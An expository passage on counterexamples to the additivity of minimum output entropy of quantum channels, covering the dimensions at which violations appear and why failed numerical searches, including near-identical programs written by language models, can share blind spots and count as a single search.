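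*Comments on Hastings' Additivity Counterexamples* (Fukuda, King and Moser, 2009) shows that Hastings' construction works for some D below 39,000 and some N below 7.8 × 10³², and that it can produce a gap above 0.0000095 nats. A single N × N matrix with N = 7.8 × 10³² has about 6 × 10⁶⁵ entries, so no computer could have found an example of that size by storing the matrices and optimising the inputs.

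Yet Fukuda and colleagues' proof shows that, as D and N grow, the probability that a random channel of this kind gives a counterexample approaches one. Derksen and Lovitz (2025), in *Constructive counterexamples to the additivity of minimum output Rényi entropy*, call the task of writing one down a "hay-in-a-haystack problem". Osawa and Nagaoka deliberately chose generic channels, but what is typical in dimension 3 is weak evidence of what is typical in dimension 39,000.

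Later work located the threshold for a related random construction. Belinschi, Collins and Nechita (2013), in *Almost one bit violation for the additivity of the minimum output entropy*, found violations once the output dimension reaches 183, and for suitable parameters the violation can be almost 1 bit. With the same construction and the usual entangled input, there is almost surely no violation in dimension 182 or below, so a program could have sampled these channels in every output dimension from 2 to 182 without finding one. Leung, Lovitz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexamples to additivity of minimum output p-Rényi entropy of quantum channels*, used a different random construction to lower the threshold from 183 to 182.

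In September 2026, Shou and Gorshkov gave the first explicit counterexample with no random choices, in *A constructive violation of additivity of minimum output von Neumann entropy*. Its input would need about 5 septillion qubits. They prove a gap of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, although the joint output entropy can be as high as 44 nats. They kept the proof simple and did not try to optimise these figures. A larger version of the construction can make the gap as large as we like.

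Another obstacle, besides dimension, was that violations are a global effect, as *The minimum entropy output of a quantum channel is locally additive* (2011) proves. Small changes to the best separate inputs do not lower the joint entropy. An optimiser that starts near those inputs will therefore report additivity even if the channel violates it.

Additivity may still hold in the cases the early searches covered. *On the extreme points of quantum channels* (2013) proves it for a class of channels whose output is a single qubit, and describes counterexamples in small dimensions as of great interest. The mistake was to treat evidence about dimensions 2 and 3 as evidence about all dimensions.

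### When several searches count as one

A second failed search is useful only if it could have found something the first one missed. Suppose there is an even chance that a program has a blind spot that hides every counterexample, perhaps because it allows too few values. If the conjecture is false and the program has no blind spot, each run finds a counterexample with probability 0.9. The table shows the probability that the conjecture is true after a number of failed runs, starting from 0.5.

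| Failed runs | Same program each time | Programs with independent blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.997 |

Repeating the same program soon stops helping, because the only doubt left is whether there are counterexamples it cannot find. New random starting points have the same limitation. Osawa and Nagaoka found that most starting points led to the same value, which was a good reason to trust the rate they computed for each channel but was not evidence about other channels.

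Programs by different people can share a blind spot too. The early searches behind the four-atom conjecture, for example, all used the same objective.

AI-written searches make this harder to judge. Ten copies of a language model given the same prompt may all choose softmax probabilities, the same optimiser and the same lower limit on probabilities. Their programs can look different and still miss the same distributions. Without reading the code, nobody can tell whether the ten failures belong in the middle or right column of the table. It is more cautious to count them as one search until someone has compared which distributions the programs can reach.

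Code that nobody has read also does more harm in a failed search than in a successful one. If a bug produces a false counterexample, someone will usually catch the error by recomputing both sides of the inequality for that distribution. But a bug that hides real counterexamples leaves no distribution to recheck, and a researcher who believes the conjecture expects the search to find none.

It therefore helps to run deliberately different searches. One program can list supports while another follows gradients, and a third can use a different objective or larger alphabets. Testing a program on a planted counterexample also takes little effort. In the example above, if a single program passes a test that rules out the blind spot, its failed run raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.91 instead of 0.65, which is higher than any number of repeat runs could raise it.
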